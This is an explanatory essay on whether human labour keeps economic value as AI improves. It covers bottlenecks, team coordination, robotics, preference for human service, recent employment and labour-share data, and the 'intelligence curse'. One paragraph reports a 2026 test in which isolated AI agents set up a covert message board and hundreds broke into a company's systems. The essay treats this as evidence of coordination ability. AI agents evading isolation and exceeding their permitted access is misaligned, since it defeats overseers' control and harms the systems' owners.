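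Whether people could still earn a living may also depend on the kind of work. Seeing, walking and handling objects come easily to people but can take a machine a lot of computation, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if essential physical work takes enough compute, it could stay with people for a long time and keep labour's share of income above zero. Better chips and algorithms would shorten that time.

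The last quantity is the price of necessities. If data centre operators outbid farmers and households for land and power, even a worker on $100 an hour might not earn enough to live on. Markets have diverted necessities from poor people before. Smith cites India in the late nineteenth century, where historians think growing crops for sale worsened a famine that killed millions. He expects governments to prevent anything similar by restricting AI's use of resources or taxing its owners. Until governments need to intervene, the most useful figure to watch is how much food, housing and energy an hour of ordinary work will buy.

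## Work that might remain for people

Comparative advantage may leave people only with work that pays too little to live on. They would do better if some work remained that machines could not do, or that buyers did not want machines to do. The no-remaining-work premise is that little such work would remain. It could be false if slow tasks hold up everything else, if machines are difficult to coordinate, if they cannot do some physical work, or if customers want a person to do the job or take responsibility for it.

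### Bottlenecks

Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, one hour in each of ten stages. If machines do nine of the stages instantly, the product still takes an hour of somebody's time. Output per worker rises tenfold and then stops rising, however fast the machines become. As a formula:

output multiplier = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

- s is the share of the original working time that machines take over.
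- k is how many times faster the machines do that part.

| Share of the work sped up | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

The formula assumes that people can move from the automated stages to the slow one. If they cannot, the gain is smaller. For example, automating all of a hospital's paperwork would increase the number of operations it performs only if the paperwork had been taking up its surgeons' time.

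The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of economic growth in 2019. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises it as a model in which AI's effect on growth depends on bottlenecks and on how easily one task can replace another. Bottlenecks can also keep labour's share of income high. In the ten-stage example, the slow stage accounts for 10% of the cost at first and nearly all of it once the other stages cost almost nothing. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call slow but essential tasks "weak links". In their simulations of the American economy, growth speeds up only gradually even when machines do most tasks, because output still depends on the tasks that people do.

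The table also shows that this protection can end abruptly. With machines that work 1,000 times faster, automating the last 1% of the work raises the multiplier from 91 to 1,000. By then, the slow task is also the most expensive one, so developers have a strong reason to automate it. In Restrepo's model, firms likewise eventually automate all bottleneck work.

Many bottlenecks would create few jobs. If a drug trial must follow patients for five years, the wait delays the drug but employs hardly anyone. A shortage of electricity also limits output without creating many jobs. Even where the bottleneck is human work, the ten-stage firm needs all its old workers only if customers buy ten times as much as before. Bottlenecks could employ a great many people during a transition, but they would not permanently protect jobs from machines that could do every task.

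### Teams of people against copies of one machine

A machine could beat every individual worker and still lose to a team. Imas and colleagues show how in their economy of fourteen people, who have these skills:

| Role | Number of people | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, because the weak skill is a bottleneck. However good the coder became at coding, her competence would never exceed 2. Raising her writing from 1 to 9 would give her a competence of 9. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would be more competent than anyone in this economy working alone, but less competent than the firm.

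Competence sets how much a firm produces per worker at a given size. Coordination determines how that amount changes as the firm grows:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

- L is the firm's competence.
- m is the number of workers, including AI copies.
- c is their average coordination score.
- The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off.
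- The last term is the cost of keeping everyone working together. If c is below 1, it shrinks as the firm grows.

A firm produces most per worker when its size, m, is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. With c at 0.75, the best size is six. Two balanced firms of six produce about 13.8 units per person, or 165 in total, while a single firm of twelve would produce 159. If c rises to 0.95, the best size is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. If c is above 1, there is no best size, because every additional worker makes the others more productive. A very large firm of AI copies could then undercut any smaller competitor.

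Imas and colleagues compare four kinds of AI, which differ in whether they are better than every person at both tasks ("supercompetent") and whether their coordination score is above 1 ("supercooperative"). Superintelligence is both. In their model, firms sell in a large market with unlimited demand and a niche market where demand never exceeds 200 units. People stop working if they would earn less than a quarter of the cost of running one AI copy.

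| | No AI | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent AI | Supercooperative AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score at each task | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI's coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Wage of coders and writers | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Wage of coordinators | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | No jobs |
| Coders and writers employed | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
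| Coordinators employed | 2 | 2 | 2 | About 1 | 0 |

Minimal AGI lowers wages because firms can copy it and the extra output lowers prices, but no one loses their job. With supercompetent AI, the coders and writers move to the niche market in two teams of six. The coordinators direct AI copies in the large market and earn more than the specialists because coordination is now the scarcer skill. With supercooperative AI, which is no better than the average person at coding or writing, one giant AI firm takes over the large market. Human firms survive only in the niche market, which is too small for a giant firm. With superintelligence, the coordinators have no work left.

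Specialists' wages barely fall when measured in units of the team's own product. A coder's pay buys about 14 units in every column. But the model contains no land or housing, so it cannot show whether the pay would cover them.

The high employment depends on people's willingness to work for a quarter of what an AI copy costs. Imas and colleagues also examine what happens if nobody will work for less than the full cost of a copy. If AI's coordination is fixed at 0.96 and its task skills improve from 3 to 3.3, a firm that employs both people and AI gradually lets its specialists go. In another case, AI's coordination improves while its task skills stay at 4, so a benchmark of individual skills would show no change. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human firms and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once, even though the human teams still have a competence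 of 5 against the AI's 4.

### How well groups of AI agents work together

Groups of AI agents have coordinated badly so far. Imas and colleagues cite research in which multi-agent systems failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, often because the agents lost information when handing over work or did not check one another's results. On planning problems whose steps had to be done in order, adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70%. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, an INSEAD working paper, finds that the failures in a catalogue of 1,642 recorded runs almost perfectly match the classic problems of organising people.

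One estimate is that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents would produce only about three to five times as much. The estimate understates the value of a group because it leaves out the time saved when agents work in parallel. Some of the failure rates date from 2025 and so reflect older models.

One incident suggests that agents can coordinate better than these results imply. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another improvised a message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown of coordination because the agents abandoned their assigned tasks. But hundreds of agents also organised a joint operation without a manager, and that ability is the last human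 advantage in the model.

The team advantage also depends on the model allowing only one type of AI, so that every copy has the same strengths and weaknesses. If a developer trained one AI with the coder's skills and another with the writer's, a mixed group of copies would also have a competence of 5, and the developer could make as many copies as it liked. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives a further reason to expect large AI organisations. AI makes central control more practical because it can record local, unwritten knowledge and process far more information than a manager can.

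Coordination is therefore probably a temporary advantage, and it might protect few people even while it lasts. Another example by Imas and colleagues has ten ordinary workers for every coordinator. Once AI is skilled enough, only the coordinators still have jobs. They make up about 1.3% of the workforce at their firms, and AI copies make up the rest. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

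### Physical work

Machines are much further from matching people at physical work than at desk work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, roughly one for every 770 workers worldwide. Most repeat fixed movements in places that engineers have arranged around them.

Some robots now cope with less predictable places. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made frequent mistakes. That October the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have employees steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. The jump in Fable 5.2's score on a simulated robotics test suggests that better general models may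 help, but a simulated test does not measure wear on a robot's parts or damage to real objects.

Robots have improved more slowly than language models partly because no collection of data on touch and force, such as the pressure on each finger as a person tightens a pipe, compares to the text on the internet. Training robots through physical practice is also slow and expensive, because real robots move at ordinary speed and break things. Simulations are faster, but they often model cloth, liquids and loose cables poorly.

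Building the robots would take time even after somebody solved these problems. The world's car makers produce about 90 million vehicles a year. If robot makers reached that rate, they would need about eleven years to build a billion robots. AI could speed up factory construction, but new mines and power lines would also take years.

AI could raise the wages of people who do physical work, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The gain would shrink if many former office workers retrained as electricians.

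Of the kinds of work that machines still do badly, physical work could employ the most people. Farming alone occupies about a quarter of the world's workers. But these jobs would no longer be protected once capable robots became common, because the robots need not be expensive. A $20,000 robot that worked without help for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, would cost about $1.40 an hour over three years, before repairs and electricity. Physical jobs could plausibly last a decade or more after desk work is automated, which would matter to a 50-year-old worker but would be too short to protect a child's future career.

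### Customers who want a person

Customers value some work because a person does it, and better machines would not directly threaten that work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance. Making coffee is easy to automate, but in one of his examples, Starbucks tried running its cafes with fewer workers, concluded that this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

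Imas argues that automation makes goods cheap, which raises people's real incomes, and that richer people spend more on services where it matters that a person provides them. American farming, for example, employed about 40% of workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, because the share of income that people spent on food fell. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between industries. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

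Rich people's spending on restaurants and tutors does not prove that they want human service for its own sake. Restaurants have had human waiters mainly because machines could not do the job, and a rich family that hires a tutor may only want its child to learn. Experiments can separate the two motives by keeping the product the same and changing whether buyers believe a person made it.

Imas reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Human-made prints gained 44% in value when the buyer would own the only copy, while AI-generated prints gained 21%. He infers that AI involvement makes a work seem endlessly reproducible. In an earlier experiment of his, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others could not have it.

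Other studies find that people rate the same paintings or music lower if they believe a machine made them, according to *Beauty Is Human (2026)*. This holds even when they say they cannot tell human and machine work apart. Columbia Business School reports that people rate works made jointly by a person and an AI between human-made and AI-made works. *Struggle Premium (2026)* describes a survey in which 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, though they may not do so when spending their own money.

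In three studies with 1,025 participants, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared simple computer games designed by people using AI with games designed by AI alone. The people gave instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds and tested the game between rounds. Another AI designed games with a single set of instructions and no chance to test the result. Buyers then stated what they would pay to play an improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain original.

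- In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people.
- Games by professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also sold for less than the AI's.
- Before seeing the AI's ideas, both amateurs and professionals expected their own games to sell for more.
- The AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. The difference was far too small to rule out chance.
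- Buyers who did not know could not tell which games people had designed.

This is better evidence than the surveys, because the buyers' own money was at stake. It is strong evidence against the hope that people will keep design jobs because they have better taste. It is weaker evidence about a general preference for human work, since an AI had written the code for every game, and playing a stranger's game for a minute involves no relationship with the designer. Someone who doesn't care who designed a puzzle might still want a person to sit with a dying parent.

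Where buyers cannot tell human work from machine work, a seller who can charge more for human work has a reason to pass off machine work as human. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets (2026)* proposes ways to treat the verification of human work as a public concern. It cites Cara, a website for artists that bans AI-generated work, as an early sign of a separate market for human work, but finds no evidence yet of a lasting price premium. Customers can more easily check that a waiter or a nurse is human.

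### How large this demand could be

The economist Philip Trammell, whose essay Imas discusses, replied in a comment under Imas's essay. He accepts that at any given time the rich spend more on human service than the poor. But people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and they still spend almost nothing on human performers. He thinks this is because inventors kept creating new products that did not need a performer, such as recordings and films. AI would speed up such inventions, so what billionaires buy today is a poor guide to what everybody would buy in a much richer world with new products.

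The market for live music illustrates his point. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) reports that a record 159 million people attended shows by the concert company Live Nation in 2025 and that its revenue passed $25 billion. That revenue is only about 0.02% of the world's yearly output, and much of it goes to things other than performers.

Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, though he expects it to stay substantial. Even a small share could pay well if output were large enough, as in the earlier example where 3% of income gave each worker $300,000. Workers would be worse off only if their share fell faster than output grew, or if land and housing became much more expensive. Good pay would also depend on the owners of machines wanting human services, because people with no other income could not support themselves just by selling services to one another.

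Imas says that the relational sector employs nearly 50 million people in the United States, just under a third of all jobs. That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the jobs that the preference for human service protects today. A nurse, for example, spends part of each shift on records and medicines, and patients may not mind if a machine does those parts. However, the sector could grow as other work disappears. Demand for human service is the most likely source of lasting work, but it depends on tastes, and people who grow up with capable machines may care less about being served by a person.

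### Work that somebody must answer for

In many countries the law requires a licensed doctor to prescribe certain medicines and a qualified auditor to sign a company's accounts. A patient or shareholder then knows whom to blame, and the threat of losing a licence gives the professional a reason to be careful. A court cannot threaten software in this way. Unions can also protect human work by contract. The Writers Guild of America won rules that require studios to disclose AI-generated material and limit their power to make writers use AI.

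Legal requirements for a person to approve an AI's decisions can preserve a job while removing most of its work. If a consultation takes a doctor 20 minutes and checking an AI's version takes two, one doctor can take responsibility for ten times as many patients. Hospitals would then need a tenth as many doctors, unless people sought far more care. A doctor who approved a decision every few seconds would still fill the legal role but would have little chance of catching mistakes.

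The law could also make an AI's owner pay for harm the AI causes, as it already makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Insurers might prefer this if machines made fewer errors than doctors. A country that dropped the requirement for a human signature could then offer cheaper services, which would put pressure on other countries to do the same.

Legislators can keep rules that reserve certain positions for people for as long as voters want them, however good machines become. The case for these rules is strongest where people care who holds power as well as whether decisions are correct, as with judges, juries and elected officials. Few people hold these positions. The United States has roughly 30,000 state judges in a labour force of about 170 million.

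## What labour markets show so far

The obsolescence argument is about what happens to wages once machines can do all paid work. No machine can do that yet, so steady employment today does not refute the argument. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages even rise slightly before they collapse.

The argument implies that even before AGI, employers should want fewer people for tasks that AI can do for less than a person charges, and that the loss should grow as AI improves. If employers kept paying as many people the same amount for such a task year after year, that would count against the argument. But job losses in a few occupations fit ordinary automation equally well, since tractors also destroyed jobs on farms. With obsolescence, unlike ordinary automation, displaced workers would find it increasingly hard to get other work at similar pay, because AI would be taking over that work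 too.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of losses comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It groups occupations into five levels of exposure, a rating of how much of an occupation's work an LLM could affect.

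Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a gap of 15%. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

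The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do a task outright. Young workers' employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with a task. This pattern is what one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff.

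Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give three reasons for caution:

- The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points at the ADP firms, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a difference that could be due to chance. The ADP firms are larger than average, and the main sample leaves out new firms, which may be where some young people now find work.
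- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so part of the later decline was a return to normal. By late 2022 they were roughly back to their position of 2018–2019, though, and young workers' employment in them has since fallen about 18 points further behind.
- Exposed jobs tend to require degrees. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated effect halves, from 18 points to 9. If something else went wrong for graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the lower figure is the better one. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case this comparison removes part of AI's real effect.

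### Interest rates and remote work

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and several critics have suggested them as the cause of the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026), economists at Google, call the diagnosis that AI is to blame "flawed". Few firms can have changed their hiring plans within weeks of ChatGPT's release, which is a problem for anyone who dates AI's effect from then. But the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also leaves the estimate almost unchanged, although the measure of sensitivity comes mainly from goods-producing industries and may fit office work badly.

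Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Junior employees learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so firms whose staff work from home may get less from hiring beginners. Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that an LLM can help with. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work.

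Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They defined junior staff by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role, so the two teams may have measured different things. The gap also appears in jobs that people can rarely do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and remote work cannot easily explain it there. The timing also fits AI better than remote work, which became common in 2020, because the gap was still growing in 2026. AI probably caused part of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

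### Graduates, and young workers outside the United States

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates, which fewer junior vacancies might be expected to cause. They used the Current Population Survey, the source of the official American unemployment rate. The result held whether they compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June to August 2026 with those of the four previous summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this wider measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either. In this survey too, unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work from home.

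These results are compatible with the ADP data, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but manages a shop instead still counts as employed. At the ADP firms, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%. Young people have evidently found other work so far, though neither study shows whether it was as good.

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in French firms. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks than in others. Fewer contracts have ended too, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as employment at other firms would suggest.

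The South Korean figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports a Bank of Korea finding that employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 94% of the losses in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment of people in their fifties rose by 230,000, mostly in the same industries. South Korea's shrinking youth population explains some of the total decline, but not why the losses were so concentrated in exposed industries.

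The same article reports one of the largest falls in employment found in any single kind of work. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, estimated that call-centre employment was 39% below its earlier trend in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. The bank cautioned that AI may not be the only cause.

### What happens to people who lose their jobs

Goldman Sachs has also studied whether displaced workers find other jobs, which is the best available way to tell obsolescence from ordinary automation. Its economists examined survey data on more than 15,000 Americans who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025. Respondents were not asked whether AI was the reason, so the economists scored each case by the occupation's exposure to AI, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the position. They treated the highest-scoring 30% as likely displaced by AI.

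UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that people who had lost such jobs since 2025 searched for about a month longer than other laid-off workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Among people who lost their jobs before 2023, a job's AI-vulnerability score made no significant difference, which suggests that something changed for workers in these jobs. But Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei described the effects as similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology. So far, then, displaced workers look more like typists in the 1980s, who had other work to move into, than like horses in the 1920s, which did not. If AI were also eliminating these workers' other options, the extra month of searching should lengthen with each new group laid off.

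### Wages and hours

Employment figures would not show a fall in pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied both employment and pay in Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

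Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, so there was little gain that could have raised wages. The study covers 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots to draft and summarise text. It is strong evidence that early chatbots changed pay very little, but it has no data on agents that can finish a project.

Newer American data also show little movement in pay. At the ADP firms, base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. Base salary excludes bonuses, commission and shares, which employers can cut more easily and which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

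IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the bank found small increases in the gaps between entry-level and experienced workers. The pay gap had grown by 1.3% compared with its pre-pandemic average, and the unemployment gap had widened by 0.6 percentage points.

Freelancers' earnings can adjust sooner than salaried workers' pay, because firms rarely cut the salaries of people they already employ. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release. Those in the most affected occupations, such as copy-editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5%. The effect is small and comes from the first version of ChatGPT, but it suggests that salaried workers' pay may be a poor early indicator of AI's effect on earnings.

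### More code, but not much more software

Programmers use AI more than almost anyone else, so their output should show AI's effects once adoption is no longer an obstacle. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

The bottleneck formula shows how this can happen. An increase of 180% means that programmers produced code 2.8 times as fast. If writing code had taken 36% of the time needed to release a program, and nothing else became faster, releases would rise by:

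1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) − 1 ≈ 30%

The 36% is only the share that makes the two figures agree. But people must still decide what to build, check that it works and fix what breaks, and faster coding can add to the checking and fixing. Hao He and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The projects produced much more code at first, but the gain faded within a few months. The code remained more complicated and continued to trigger more automatic warnings.

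The weak response of downloads suggests that customers' time is another limit. Extra programs have little economic value if nobody has time to try them, and better AI would not give customers more time.

Programmers' own impressions of these gains are unreliable. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but their misjudgement is a reason to prefer measured output to surveys of how productive people feel.

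### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to August 2026. At that rate, it would reach 50% in early 2031, although new technologies often spread faster once they are established.

Individuals have adopted AI sooner than firms. Surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that nearly half of American workers had already used generative AI by 2025. Part of the gap arises because a bakery with three employees and a bank with 200,000 each count as one firm. Staff may also use a chatbot without the owner knowing. Neither figure measures how much work AI does, since a firm that uses it to polish a monthly newsletter counts the same as one that has handed its accounts to AI agents.

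### The falling labour share

Owners of capital are receiving a record share of American income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share in nonfarm businesses at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The average for this decade is about 55.6%, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*. If workers had received that share of the third quarter's output, their pay would have been about 5% higher.

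Small movements between quarters mean little, because the bureau often revises its estimates.

| Quarter | Published labour share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54.1%, later 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.9%, later 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0%, after the bureau revised its data back to 2021 |

The last figure does not mean that the share recovered in the summer, because the bureau calls 53.0% the lowest on record, so its revised figure for the second quarter cannot be lower. A different measure, of the whole economy, is also at a low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which less than half of national income went to workers' pay and benefits.

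Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.1%. Workers' share of output fell because pay grew more slowly than output.

AI is one of several possible causes of the decades-long fall in the labour share. GDN Online attributes the fall to weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, with automation and perhaps AI contributing more recently. The number of jobs lost to AI seems far too small to explain the recent fall. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI replaces about 25,000 American jobs a month and creates about 9,000, a net loss of 16,000 a month, or about 190,000 a year, in a country with roughly 160 million employees. Even if all the lost pay went to owners, the labour share would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

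AI could reduce labour's share of income without replacing any workers. Chip makers and cloud companies are earning large profits from the boom in data centre investment, and those profits count as income from capital. A fall in labour's share for this reason would be an effect of AI, but it would depend on that boom and would not be evidence that human work has lost its value.

Productivity shows no clear sign of mass replacement either. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but single quarters vary widely. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, interpreted the growth in early 2026 as a recovery from the slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022.

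### Why the total effects are small

AI systems now do very well on many tests of professional work, yet their effect on total employment and wages is hard to find. The systems may be less capable on the job than the tests suggest, or they may be capable but few firms have reorganised their work to use them. It may also be that AI affects wages before it affects jobs, as Imas, Koh and Legg argue. In an essay of 29 October 2026, reported by the Italian station Radio Radio, they call stable employment weak evidence that AI is having no effect.

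Researchers cannot tell from national totals which of these three explanations is right, because employment could stay steady for now under any of them. They would have to follow firms that begin to use AI heavily and measure those firms' output, staffing and pay.

| Explanation | Output per worker at heavy users | Jobs in exposed work at heavy users | Pay for exposed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is less capable than tests suggest | Little change | Little change | Little change |
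| Adoption is slow | Large rise | Fall, unless the firm sells much more | Little change until more firms adopt |
| Wages move before jobs | Rise | Little change | Fall, first for freelancers and new recruits |

The comparison would be most convincing if offices received the AI in random order. Otherwise, growing firms might adopt it sooner, and their growth would hide any jobs it replaced.

Limited capability may explain the Danish results, at least for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. The very low scores on the Remote Labor Index in 2025 also fit this explanation, since no employer could have replaced many people with such agents, even if it wanted to. The explanation became weaker during 2026 as agents improved, and slow adoption now probably accounts for more of the gap between AI's test scores and its effect on employment.

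The idea that wages move first has the least support so far. In the ADP data, hiring of young people fell while base pay hardly moved. The Upwork result supports the idea, but it is old and covers a small part of the workforce. Current rates for freelance translation, design and programming would be a better test than salaries, especially if researchers compared prices for the same work before and after the agents of 2026 could do it.

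## Income and bargaining power without valuable labour

Even if the obsolescence argument is right and human work loses nearly all its market value, people would not necessarily be poor. Their income would depend on who owned compute, land and shares, and on what governments collected and paid out.

The same small economy has 1,000 workers, a yearly output of $100 million and a labour share of 60%. This time output rises twentyfold, to $2 billion, while the labour share falls to 1% and prices stay the same. Pay drops from $60,000 to $20,000 per worker, and income from capital grows from $40 million to $1.98 billion. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the distribution of public share ownership among American households in 2023. If the 1,000 workers own all the capital in the same proportions, their incomes change as follows.

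| Group | Share of capital | Average income before | Average income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% | $2.2 million | $107 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $233,000 | $8.6 million |
| Next 40% | 6% | $66,000 | $317,000 |
| Poorest half | 1% | $60,800 | $59,600 |

The poorest half gain nothing on average from a twentyfold rise in output. For those who own no shares, who made up 42% of Americans in 2022, income falls from $60,000 to $20,000. A tax of about 2% on capital income, shared equally among everyone, would bring them back to $60,000, and a 10% tax would give each person $198,000. If output only doubled, pay would fall to $2,000, and bringing them back to $60,000 would take a 29% tax. With enough growth, a small tax could prevent poverty, but it is less clear why the people who controlled the capital would agree to pay it.

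### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay he later expanded into a series with Rudolf Laine, Drago expects that they would not. He argues that states and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A state that lives on taxes from workers gains when schools, roads and fair courts make the workers more productive. An oil state can live on its oil, and needs only enough trained people to extract and export it. Many such countries have stayed poor, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

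Drago thinks AGI would make every government depend on AI companies for revenue, as oil states depend on oil. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the state would no longer earn anything back by paying for schools. He also expects the curse to last longer than the oil curse, because oil states have a reason to develop other industries before demand for oil falls, whereas nobody would need to move on from AGI.

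Not all oil states fit this account. Drago quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 a person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in extreme poverty. Eibl and Hertog concluded that oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when they fear a movement that could overthrow them, as Oman's did during a left-wing insurgency in the 1960s and 1970s. Omanis got hospitals because the state needed their loyalty, even though it hardly needed their labour. This supports Drago's view that rulers follow incentives, but it also shows that the incentive need not come from people's labour.

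Norway seems a more hopeful example because it shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but it doesn't show that democracy would survive if the population's work became worthless. Norway has generous public services and has saved its oil revenue in a state fund worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each resident. However, it was a democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil. Oil and gas make up only about a fifth of its output, and most adults work and pay taxes.

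Pensioners are a better test. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly. Pensioners cannot strike, but governments are reluctant to cut pensions because so many pensioners vote. However, workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Owners of robot factories would not have this reason to support people without property, since they do not expect to lose their own. Pensioners' votes also protect their pensions only as long as the state obeys election results.

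### Gradual disempowerment

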